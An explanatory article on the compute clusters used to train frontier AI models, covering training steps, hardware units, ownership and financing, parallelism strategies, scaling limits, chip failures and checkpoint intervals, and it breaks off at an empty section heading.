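# Compute clusters for training frontier AI models, and what insiders and the public know about them

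## What is a frontier training run, and what does it run on?

A training run is one continuous effort to produce an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence when its developer trains it. Training one usually occupies a cluster, a set of specialised chips networked to work on a single job, for weeks or months. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose main stage of training took about 54 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, now lists two much larger sites, each with the computing capacity of more than a million H100s.

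In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and they call this growth a major driver of improving AI capabilities. Forecasting AI therefore partly means forecasting clusters. Developers and their suppliers can see plans and results that everyone else has to estimate, and some insiders even claim that only a few hundred people understand what is coming.

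### One training step

Language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the chips load a batch of this text, and for every position in it the model computes a probability for each token that might come next.

The chips then compare the prediction with the text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1.

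Next comes the gradient. Working backwards from the error through the layers of the model, the chips calculate for every parameter how fast the average error over the batch would change if that parameter rose very slightly. Then each parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

If a parameter is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate (the step size, which the developer chooses) is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. Developers use refinements of this rule that also take past gradients into account. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, each time with a new batch.

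Updating one parameter is simple, but a run typically updates hundreds of billions of them using terabytes of data, according to Duan and colleagues. No single chip could do this in a useful time, so engineers divide the model and the data over thousands of chips. The chips have to stay synchronized and exchange results at every step. If the job hangs, all of them sit idle. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's full state that engineers can use to restart the run or test the model at that point.

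### Four uses for the same chips

The cycle above is pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the update adjusts the parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing. This work is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and it uses the same kind of chip as answering a customer's question.

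Developers also use computation for experiments, testing data mixtures, model designs and settings in smaller runs before they commit a cluster to a large one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by models. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI based it on press reports of total spending and its own cost estimates for each released model. Even if it is off by a factor of two, final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending.

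AI developers also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing capacity in 2025 roughly equally between research and development and inference for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave more detailed figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a public share offering. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (computing capacity) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude.

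Business Standard, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from an amended version of the filing that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Staff use Claude to run experiments, process training data and write code.

Anthropic calls its capacity "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply, so chips used for a training run could have been earning revenue instead. Even an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a developer has therefore does not know how large its next run will be.

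### From chip to site

The basic unit of hardware is the AI chip. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. They all have many small arithmetic circuits that multiply tables of numbers in parallel, and fast memory that keeps those circuits supplied with data.

A server combines several chips with ordinary processors, storage and very fast links between the chips. Servers stand in racks, but Nvidia's recent designs have largely removed the distinction between the two. The GB200 NVL72, for example, fills a rack and works as one server with 72 GPUs. "GB200" properly means a module with two B200 GPUs, but it is sometimes used for a single GPU, so a report of 50,000 GB200s might mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database reports that industry sources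 who write of "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean single GPUs, and that Epoch cross-checks each case.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,833 watts per GPU for this server, so one such rack needs about 132 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred average American homes.

A building holds hundreds of racks, along with network switches, storage, cooling and power equipment. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, two buildings were operating in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the chips were B200s, the capacity Epoch AI recorded is equivalent to about 100,000 GPUs across the two buildings, or some 700 racks in each.

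A site is one or more neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings stand less than 10 km apart, and its definition adds that they "may or may not be networked together". A site may therefore hold one cluster or several. Two halls at the same site may lack a link fast enough for a joint training run, hold different generations of chip, or serve different tenants. Whether a run can extend beyond one site is a separate engineering question. Pilz and colleagues use a term closer to "cluster", "AI supercomputer", for a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training, though they caution that theoretical performance does not always translate into usefulness for a large run. A site's capacity limits what a developer could train there, but it is weak evidence that anyone has trained something of that size.

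### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that is less precise but faster to process. Over a full day at that speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

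Nvidia's data sheet lists twice this speed, but that figure is for computation with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips values set to zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so a calculation based on the data sheet's figure would usually overstate the chip's speed by a factor of two.

Because clusters contain many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance:

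H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

A B200 in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents. The two buildings at Abilene have a peak of 5.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 255,000 H100 equivalents. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it leaves out memory and networking. Epoch AI acknowledges that how useful a chip really is depends on the work it does.

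Power is the other common measure of size. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves computers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, power conversion and other building loads. In March 2026, Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI calculates that in a typical installation at peak load, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, all IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. Each watt of GPU power therefore requires about 2.44 watts of facility power.

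Companies often quote gigawatts without specifying which measure of power they mean. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that this refers to IT power. If it does, Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's compute is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, but otherwise the figure would be just over a million.

Utilisation, which papers call model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that does useful model arithmetic. For Llama 3 it was 38% to 41%. Chips lose the rest when they wait for data from memory or from other chips, or repeat calculations whose results did not fit in memory. At 40% utilisation, an H100 with a theoretical peak of 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per day performs about 0.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of useful arithmetic per day.

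### Who builds, owns and pays

The developers are the companies that design and train the models. Epoch AI follows five at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company formerly called xAI.

Cloud companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the capacity they use. SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google, although it also supplies its own frontier developer, SpaceXAI. Governments and universities ran many of the big machines of the 2010s, but their share has since fallen. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

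Most developers use chips from Nvidia, which competes with AMD. Google and Amazon produce chips for their own data centres and the customers who rent capacity there. Google designs chips, trains models and rents out capacity, and at the end of 2025 Epoch AI ranked it as the world's largest owner of AI computing capacity.

Utilities and grid operators decide when a site gets its electricity. New sites may need grid connections, network upgrades and extra generation, and regulators have started to ask who should pay. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK).

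Lenders also help fund the clusters. The combined capital spending of the five big cloud owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, so they would need to draw on reserves or outside money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, concludes from company filings that a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, with the chip company Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of that debt. A newsletter is weak evidence for a sum this large, but Anthropic's prospectus does list very large chip leases with Broadcom.

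A single site can involve most of these parties. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle put up money, Mortenson did construction work, and American Electric Power is involved in supplying electricity. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database and a user for only 71, and it labels some of these names as speculative.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing capacity, have invested in it, buy its models and sell competing ones (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Fortune, 2026). Broadcom and Nvidia were among the partners lined up for a $26 billion share placement alongside the public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In its list of business risks, Anthropic warned investors that its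 cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its operations and its need for computation, and use what they learn to compete with it.

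## How do tens of thousands of chips train one model together?

A frontier model does not fit in the memory of any single chip, so engineers have to divide it up before training can start. During training, the chips store several numbers for every parameter. With Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), a typical breakdown is:

- 2 bytes for the copy of the parameter that enters the calculations
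- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, which can register very small updates
- 4 bytes for a running average of past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes of memory. That would fill 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of an H100. Developers who keep gradients in a 4-byte format need 18 bytes per parameter, or 225 chips. Nvidia (2026) uses the 18-byte figure in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* and calculates that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 7,300 gigabytes.

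The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results that the backward calculation needs again. For the same Llama model, Nvidia estimates that these take up about another 5,600 gigabytes. For DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Nvidia calculates that each of 256 chips would need 199.5 gigabytes, including 131 for activations. Engineers reduce this by storing activations as 8-bit numbers, moving some to the memory of the server's ordinary processors, or discarding some and recalculating them later. Recalculating all of them adds about a third to the computation, but Nvidia's method of recalculating only some adds less than 5%.

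Once the model is divided, the chips have to exchange data, which is much faster within a server than between servers. In the H100 servers described in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Nvidia's NVLink connections carry up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction per chip. The network adapter that links each chip to other servers carries 50 gigabytes per second, a ninth as much.

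Distance adds delay too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the delays in a Meta network. Compared with the delay within a rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Engineers therefore choose how to divide the model based partly on how much traffic each method creates and how long the chips can wait for it.

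### Data parallelism and sharding

The simplest method, data parallelism, is to copy the model. Each copy, or replica, processes a different part of the batch and calculates its own gradients. The replicas then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their parameters stay identical. If one replica gets a gradient of 1.8 for a parameter and another gets 2.2 from an equal amount of text, both use 2.0, the gradient one machine would have calculated from the whole batch.

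Meta's replicas average their gradients in a ring. With four replicas, each chip cuts its gradients into four portions and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After three passes, every chip holds the finished sum for one portion, and three more passes distribute the finished portions to all the chips. Each chip sends six portions in total, or 1.5 times the size of its gradients. With more replicas, this multiple rises towards 2 but never reaches it, so adding replicas barely changes how much each chip sends.

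This exchange happens only once per step, and much of it can run while the chips are still calculating gradients for other layers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), another Meta paper, reports that data-parallel transfers are large but often add little time because they run during computation. The transfers can therefore use the slower links between racks, and Meta even sends them between buildings.

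Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every replica stores the same optimiser data. Sharding removes the duplicates by making each replica responsible for a fraction of the parameters. A chip receives the summed gradients for its fraction, updates those parameters and sends the new values to the others. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the training system of TikTok's owner ByteDance, notes that sharding the optimiser data and gradients adds no communication. The ring already collects sums in one half and distributes results in the other, and the update fits between them.

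If only the optimiser data is sharded, Nvidia's 18 bytes per parameter become 6 + 12/d, where d is the number of replicas. With six replicas, that is 8 bytes. More replicas bring the figure closer to 6 but never below it, because every replica still has a full set of working parameters and gradients.

Full sharding divides the parameters as well. Each chip then has to fetch a layer's parameters from the others shortly before using them, in both the forward and the backward calculation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) compared full sharding with the combination of methods described below, on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch. On 384 chips, full sharding reached 144 trillion operations per second per chip and the combination reached 153. On 1,536 chips, full sharding fell to 44 and the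 combination to 141. Full sharding slowed because each chip had less to compute between exchanges, so communication took up more of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to full sharding, because developers can also combine it with other methods, and many now do.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside a single layer among chips. Most of a layer's work is multiplying its input by large tables of parameters. Narayanan and colleagues describe the split for a block with two such tables. The first table is divided by columns, so each chip can compute its share of the intermediate values without data from the others. The second is divided by rows to match.

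Suppose the intermediate values are 3 and 5, on two different chips, and the second table multiplies them by 2 and 4. A single chip would calculate 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. With the split, one chip gets 6 and the other gets 20, and they have to add these results before the next layer can start.

For real layers the chips add whole tables of partial results. This happens twice per layer in the forward calculation and twice in the backward one, for every portion of the batch. The amount each chip sends per layer is

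8 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t

values, where b is the number of text sequences in the portion, s their length in tokens, h the number of values that represent each token, and t the number of chips sharing the layer.

The chips are usually idle during these exchanges. Si and colleagues report that tensor-parallel communication is often "fully exposed", meaning that all of it lengthens the step. Engineers therefore try to keep the group within one server, or within a rack if its chips share fast links. Very large groups also use the arithmetic circuits less efficiently, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the table and so performs smaller multiplications.

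Developers may also split each very long text sequence across chips, a method called context parallelism. The chips then exchange data in the attention layers, where the model relates tokens across the whole sequence. Nvidia recommends this method for sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more and finds that below 4,000 the overhead usually outweighs the benefit.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different groups of chips, called stages. A 128-layer model split into 64 stages has two layers per stage. Each stage sends its output to the next, and gradients later travel back through the stages. Only neighbouring stages communicate, and they send b × s × h values in each direction, far less than tensor parallelism requires, so the slower links between servers and racks can carry the traffic.

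Engineers split the batch into micro-batches, because if the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be working at any moment. While the second stage works on the first micro-batch, the first stage can work on the next one, and so on until every stage is busy.

Some idle time remains, because the last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to arrive and the pipeline has to empty before the parameters can be updated. With p stages, each stage loses the time of p − 1 micro-batches. It does useful work for the time of m micro-batches, so the ratio of idle to useful time is

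(p − 1)/m

With 8 pipeline stages and 64 micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 7/64, or about 11%. With only 8 micro-batches, the ratio is 7/8, so the chips are idle for almost half of the total time.

Engineers reduce this idle time in two main ways. They can use more micro-batches, but each replica then needs a larger share of the data per step. They can also use interleaving, which gives each group of chips several separate blocks of layers instead of one continuous block. With v blocks per group, the idle ratio falls to (p − 1)/(v × m), but data crosses between groups v times as often.

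Pipeline parallelism is not always worthwhile. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented language model trained without it on H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory. The paper recommends considering this approach when memory is sufficient and the batch is small. Small batches are also where the formula gives the largest loss.

### Expert parallelism

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers replace one large block of parameters with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each such layer has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8 per token, plus one additional expert that processes every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 685 billion parameters are used for each token.

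This saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts still have to be stored. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In each layer with experts, every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and those chips send back the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 of these layers, so the forward calculation needs 116 exchanges and the backward calculation needs another 116.

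In an example from Nvidia, an exchange of 200 megabytes per chip takes at least 4 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. Over a whole training step, such exchanges can add up to hundreds or thousands of milliseconds. Small experts finish their calculations quickly, so the chips have little computation to do while the data moves. Nvidia found that, before optimisation, expert traffic took 40% to 60% of the training time on H100s when it had to cross between servers, and around 20% when it stayed on fast links.

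The router can also send too many tokens to one expert, which overloads the chip that holds it while other chips wait. Developers train the router to distribute tokens more evenly, but the load still varies from batch to batch.

### A trillion parameters on 3,072 chips

Narayanan and colleagues published a complete layout for a trillion-parameter model in 2021. They used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, and servers with eight A100 chips, the predecessors of the H100. Every token passed through all of the model's parameters, so there were no experts to place. The layout had:

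- 8 chips sharing each layer through tensor parallelism
- 64 pipeline stages, each with two of the model's 128 layers
- 6 replicas of the whole model

The training job ran 6 replicas of the model, each split into 64 stages. Each stage ran on one server with 8 chips, so a replica took up 64 servers, or 512 chips, and the whole job needed 384 servers, or 3,072 chips.

Each chip held about 2 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these took up about 32 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, leaving room for activations. Without replicas, 512 chips could still have stored the model, but training would have taken six times as long.

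Each step processed 3,072 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens, with 512 sequences going to each replica. If each micro-batch was one sequence, the pipeline's idle ratio was 63/512, or about 12%, and interleaving the two layers on each server would have halved this to 6%. At the total speed of 502 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a step took roughly 100 seconds.

The formulas also give the traffic shown in the table, assuming one sequence per micro-batch and 2 bytes per value. The figures exclude any extra traffic from recalculating activations. The last column shows how long the transfers would take over the cluster's network between servers, which provided 25 gigabytes per second per chip.

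| Method | Chips or stages in a group | Each chip sends per step | Time over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 8 chips | about 750 GB | 30 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism, interleaved | 64 stages | about 27 GB | 1 second |
| Data parallelism | 6 replicas | about 7 GB | 0.3 seconds |

The tensor-parallel traffic alone would have added 30 seconds to a 100-second step if it had gone over the network. Inside a server, it could use much faster links. The other two methods sent so little data that the network could handle it, even though their groups spanned many racks.

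The chips reached 163 trillion operations per second each, 52% of their theoretical peak. That figure includes forward calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, which raised the work from the normal 6 or so operations per parameter per token to about 8. Excluding the repeated work, the chips used about 39% of their peak.

### Larger clusters and 72-chip racks

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance reported training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 55.2% utilisation, which they calculated was 1.34 times what Megatron-LM achieved. That implies about 41% for Megatron-LM, which is close to the corrected figure for 2021.

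ByteDance's MegaScale combined the same basic methods. It used tensor parallelism within each server, and data and pipeline parallelism across servers. Much of the gain came from splitting transfers into small pieces and running them during calculations. ByteDance also changed the model so that two parts of each layer could run at the same time, and limited how far back in the text the attention layers reached from each token.

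ByteDance also adopted an optimiser called LAMB, which allowed a batch four times as large without loss of accuracy in its experiments. The pipeline then fills and empties once instead of four times for the same amount of data. Jiang and colleagues report that this cut idle time by 87.5%, though the formula above gives 75%.

Newer hardware has changed which layouts make sense. In the GB200 NVL72, all 72 chips in the rack share fast links, compared with 8 in a typical H100 server. *LatentMoE* (2026), a paper on the design of mixture-of-experts models, gives the speed of these links as 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per chip. Nvidia measured how long it takes to send tokens to their experts on both systems:

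| Chips sharing the experts | H100 servers | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 16 | 1.49 ms | 0.58 ms |
| 32 | 3.06 ms | 0.61 ms |
| 64 | 4.63 ms | 0.68 ms |

With 8 chips, the difference is less than a factor of two. With 64, the H100s have to send most of the tokens between servers and take almost seven times as long.

Nvidia's layout for DeepSeek-V3 takes advantage of this. It divides 256 chips into 4 pipeline stages of 64. For the expert layers, the 64 chips in a stage form one group, with 4 of the 256 experts on each chip. For the attention layers, which have no experts, the same 64 chips are data-parallel copies. Multiplying all the factors together would give far too many chips, because the data-parallel and expert-parallel groups use the same hardware. Older software made both kinds of layer share a single arrangement, which often forced developers to use more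 chips or slower links.

Nvidia trained the same model on 1,024 H100s. It spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and split each attention layer between two chips. The report describes eight pipeline stages, though its appendix lists four. To hide the expert traffic, the software ran the forward calculation of one micro-batch alongside the backward calculation of another. This cut the time spent waiting for communication from 30–40% of each step to under 5%, but reserving some of each chip's circuits for transfers made matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient.

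The GB200s reached 1,048 trillion useful operations per second per chip, almost three times the H100s' 368. Most of the improvement came from faster chips, since a GB200's theoretical peak is about 2.5 times an H100's. Utilisation, measured against the 8-bit peak, was about 21% on the GB200s and 19% on the H100s. The main benefit of the rack was that engineers no longer needed the elaborate measures for hiding communication.

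Comparing these lower percentages with MegaScale's 55.2% understates the newer systems' performance, because a chip's peak speed doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, while parts of the calculation still run in more precise formats. On GB200s, moving DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit training, with a somewhat different layout, raised the actual speed by only 22%. Utilisation therefore fell from about 34% of the 16-bit peak to about 21% of the 8-bit peak, even though training was faster. Anyone who estimates a training run from the number of chips needs to know which peak a utilisation figure refers to.

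The benchmarks also avoid the delays that overloaded experts cause in real training, because Nvidia forced the router to distribute tokens evenly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes an open-source training system, uses random routing for the same purpose and presents its results as a reference for system performance rather than for how quickly a model learns. It also warns against comparing its figures directly with Nvidia's, since the chips, fast-link groups, models and batches differ.

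The largest layout with published details comes from Meta. Salpekar and colleagues tested a system with 98,000 chips and settled on dividing it into 10 to 20 replicas, or about 4,900 to 9,800 chips each. With more replicas, one failure would have interrupted fewer chips, but each replica has to hold the complete model. Meta combined all the methods above within each replica.

Meta and ByteDance both kept tensor parallelism on the fastest links. Meta placed each replica within one building or zone and sent only the gradient averages over longer distances. ByteDance had given its data-parallel groups priority for the closer connections and let pipelines cross between sections of its network. Their networks and models differed, and there is probably no single best order of priority for data and pipeline parallelism.

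### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

Suppose a developer tries to speed up training of the trillion-parameter model from 2021 by increasing the number of replicas from 6 to 48, for a total of 24,576 chips. If the batch stays at 3,072 sequences, each replica receives only 64 of them, and the pipeline's idle ratio rises from 12% to 98%. Interleaving lowers the ratio to 49%, but eight times as many chips would still make training at most 5.7 times as fast.

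Communication reduces the gain further. Each chip still exchanges gradients for the same 2 billion parameters, but it now has an eighth as much computation to overlap with the transfer. Many exchanges also have a fixed delay, however little data they carry. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model, on up to 4,096 chips of a Swiss supercomputer. The engineers found that communication and system integration limited them more than the chips' peak speed did. Frequent small exchanges were a particular problem, because their delays accumulated even when the links had spare capacity.

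Better software recovers some of this time. Meta wrote its own communication library for Llama 4, and Si and colleagues report that it shortened training steps by up to 12% compared with Nvidia's standard library. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, an improvement of that size is equivalent to adding thousands of chips, although 12% is the maximum and the typical gain may have been smaller.

Stragglers are chips that run slower than the rest, for instance because of a hardware fault. All the replicas need the averaged gradients before they can continue, so one slow chip can hold up the entire job. If every chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, a job with 100 chips would have a straggler in about 1% of steps, a job with 10,000 chips in about 63%, and a job with 100,000 chips in practically every step.

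Finding the slow chip is hard because the others appear slow too. Meta's software adds up how long each chip spends in joint exchanges. Most chips arrive early and spend a long time waiting, so the one with the shortest total is usually the one the others were waiting for. Chips that fail outright cause longer interruptions.

Developers can keep more chips busy by enlarging the batch. In the example with 48 replicas, eight times as many sequences per step would return the idle ratio to its original value. But a larger batch does not always produce proportionally more learning.

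A gradient computed from a limited sample of text is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so four times as much text cuts the error in half. While the error is large, a bigger batch clearly improves the update, and the model needs fewer steps. Once the error is small compared with the gradient itself, more text hardly changes the direction of the update, so the developer spends more computation on each step without saving many steps. The critical batch size is the approximate point where this starts. It depends on the model, the data and the optimiser, and ByteDance's experience with LAMB suggests that developers can move it to some extent. Very large batches can also make training less stable.

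The limit on batch size also limits how quickly a run can finish. Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark used 33.6 million tokens per step, though it tested speed and not whether that batch size is good for learning. At this size, a run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 298,000 steps. Salpekar and colleagues report an average of about 20 seconds per step on Meta's large cluster, and at that pace the run would last 69 days. If a larger batch no longer reduces the number of steps, the developer can finish sooner only by shortening each step, and communication and idle time then take up a growing share of the step.

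Larger clusters are easier to use efficiently when the model is also larger, because each token then requires more arithmetic. In the Megatron-LM tests, chips ran at 44% of their peak speed when 32 of them trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and at 52% when 3,072 trained the trillion-parameter model. Mixtures of experts benefit less, because adding experts increases the memory a model needs, and therefore the number of chips, but not the arithmetic per token.

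## What happens when chips fail during a run?

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops all the others, since its replica can no longer contribute to the averaged gradients. The other replicas usually can't continue without it, because standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a job starts. In the usual remedy, which Salpekar and colleagues describe, every chip stops, reconnects to the others and reloads the last checkpoint. The run then repeats the steps completed since that checkpoint.

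Larger clusters also fail more often. For identical parts, *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives the general rule:

mean time between failures of the system = mean time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked the rule against 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 chips in total. It held fairly well for jobs with more than 32 chips. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day, from which they projected a failure every 1.8 hours for a job with 16,384 chips and every 14 minutes for one with 131,072. (They also report 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024 chips, which is hard to square with that rate. It implies about 29 hours.)

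### Meta's log of the Llama 3 run

Meta published a log of interruptions from 54 days of pre-training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
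| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory | 91 | 22% |
| Other GPU faults | 29 | 7% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 30 | 7% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts and differ from those printed in Meta's table. Faulty GPUs make up 35% (148 out of 419), not the printed 30.1%, and GPU problems of all kinds make up 64%, not 58.7%.

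Over the 54 days, an unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average. Some later papers report a hardware failure about every 2.8 hours, but that figure also counts planned stops and software bugs. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a cluster of 100,000 chips, 6.1 times as many, would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

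The rate per chip varies between runs, though. Duan and colleagues cite an older Meta run in which 992 chips had over 40 interruptions in two weeks, more than five times the Llama 3 rate per chip. A more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, compared with 3.8 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. At the lower rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would go about 50 minutes between interruptions. But Salpekar and colleagues, citing Meta's production data, put the interval at 18 minutes, and their headline result depends heavily on that number.

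### How often to save

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys, but saving one takes time. The file is often terabytes in size. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, explains that storing it can take longer than a training step and that copying data out of the chips' memory disrupts their calculations. Engineers therefore have to balance the time lost to saving checkpoints against the time lost to repeating steps after a failure.

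John Young published an approximate solution in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it again from the time lost per failure:

lost time = (F ÷ T) × S + T ÷ 2 + R

F is the mean time between failures, T the interval between checkpoints, S the time to save one, and R the time to restart. The run saves F ÷ T times between failures, at a cost of S each time. A failure occurs on average halfway through an interval, so the run repeats T ÷ 2 of work. The restart time does not depend on T. The total is smallest when saving and repeating cost the same amount of time, which gives Young's formula:

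T = √(2 × S × F)

Suppose saving a checkpoint pauses training for 30 seconds. With 185 minutes between failures, as in the Llama 3 run, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 185), or 13.6 minutes. Between two failures, the run loses about 7 minutes to saving and 7 to repeated work, about 7% of the time. With 30 minutes between failures, the best interval falls to 5.5 minutes and the loss rises to 18%. Cutting the save time to 5 seconds would bring the loss back to about 7%.

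S includes only the time when training is paused. Saxena and colleagues at Nvidia note that a save may take several minutes in the background but pause training for only seconds. On Meta's research clusters, saving took about five minutes. Kokolis and colleagues calculated that a 12,000-chip job could spend 90% of its time on useful training only if saving took around 10 seconds or the failure rate fell from 6.5 to about 1 per thousand servers per day.

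ByteDance has since developed a system that saves at every step, whereas developers often save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. The system adds less than 0.9% to the training time. It keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup.

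Better checkpoints do little to shorten restarts. A 10-minute restart takes up about 5% of a run's time if failures come every 185 minutes, but a third of it if they come every 30 minutes.

### Hangs and slow chips

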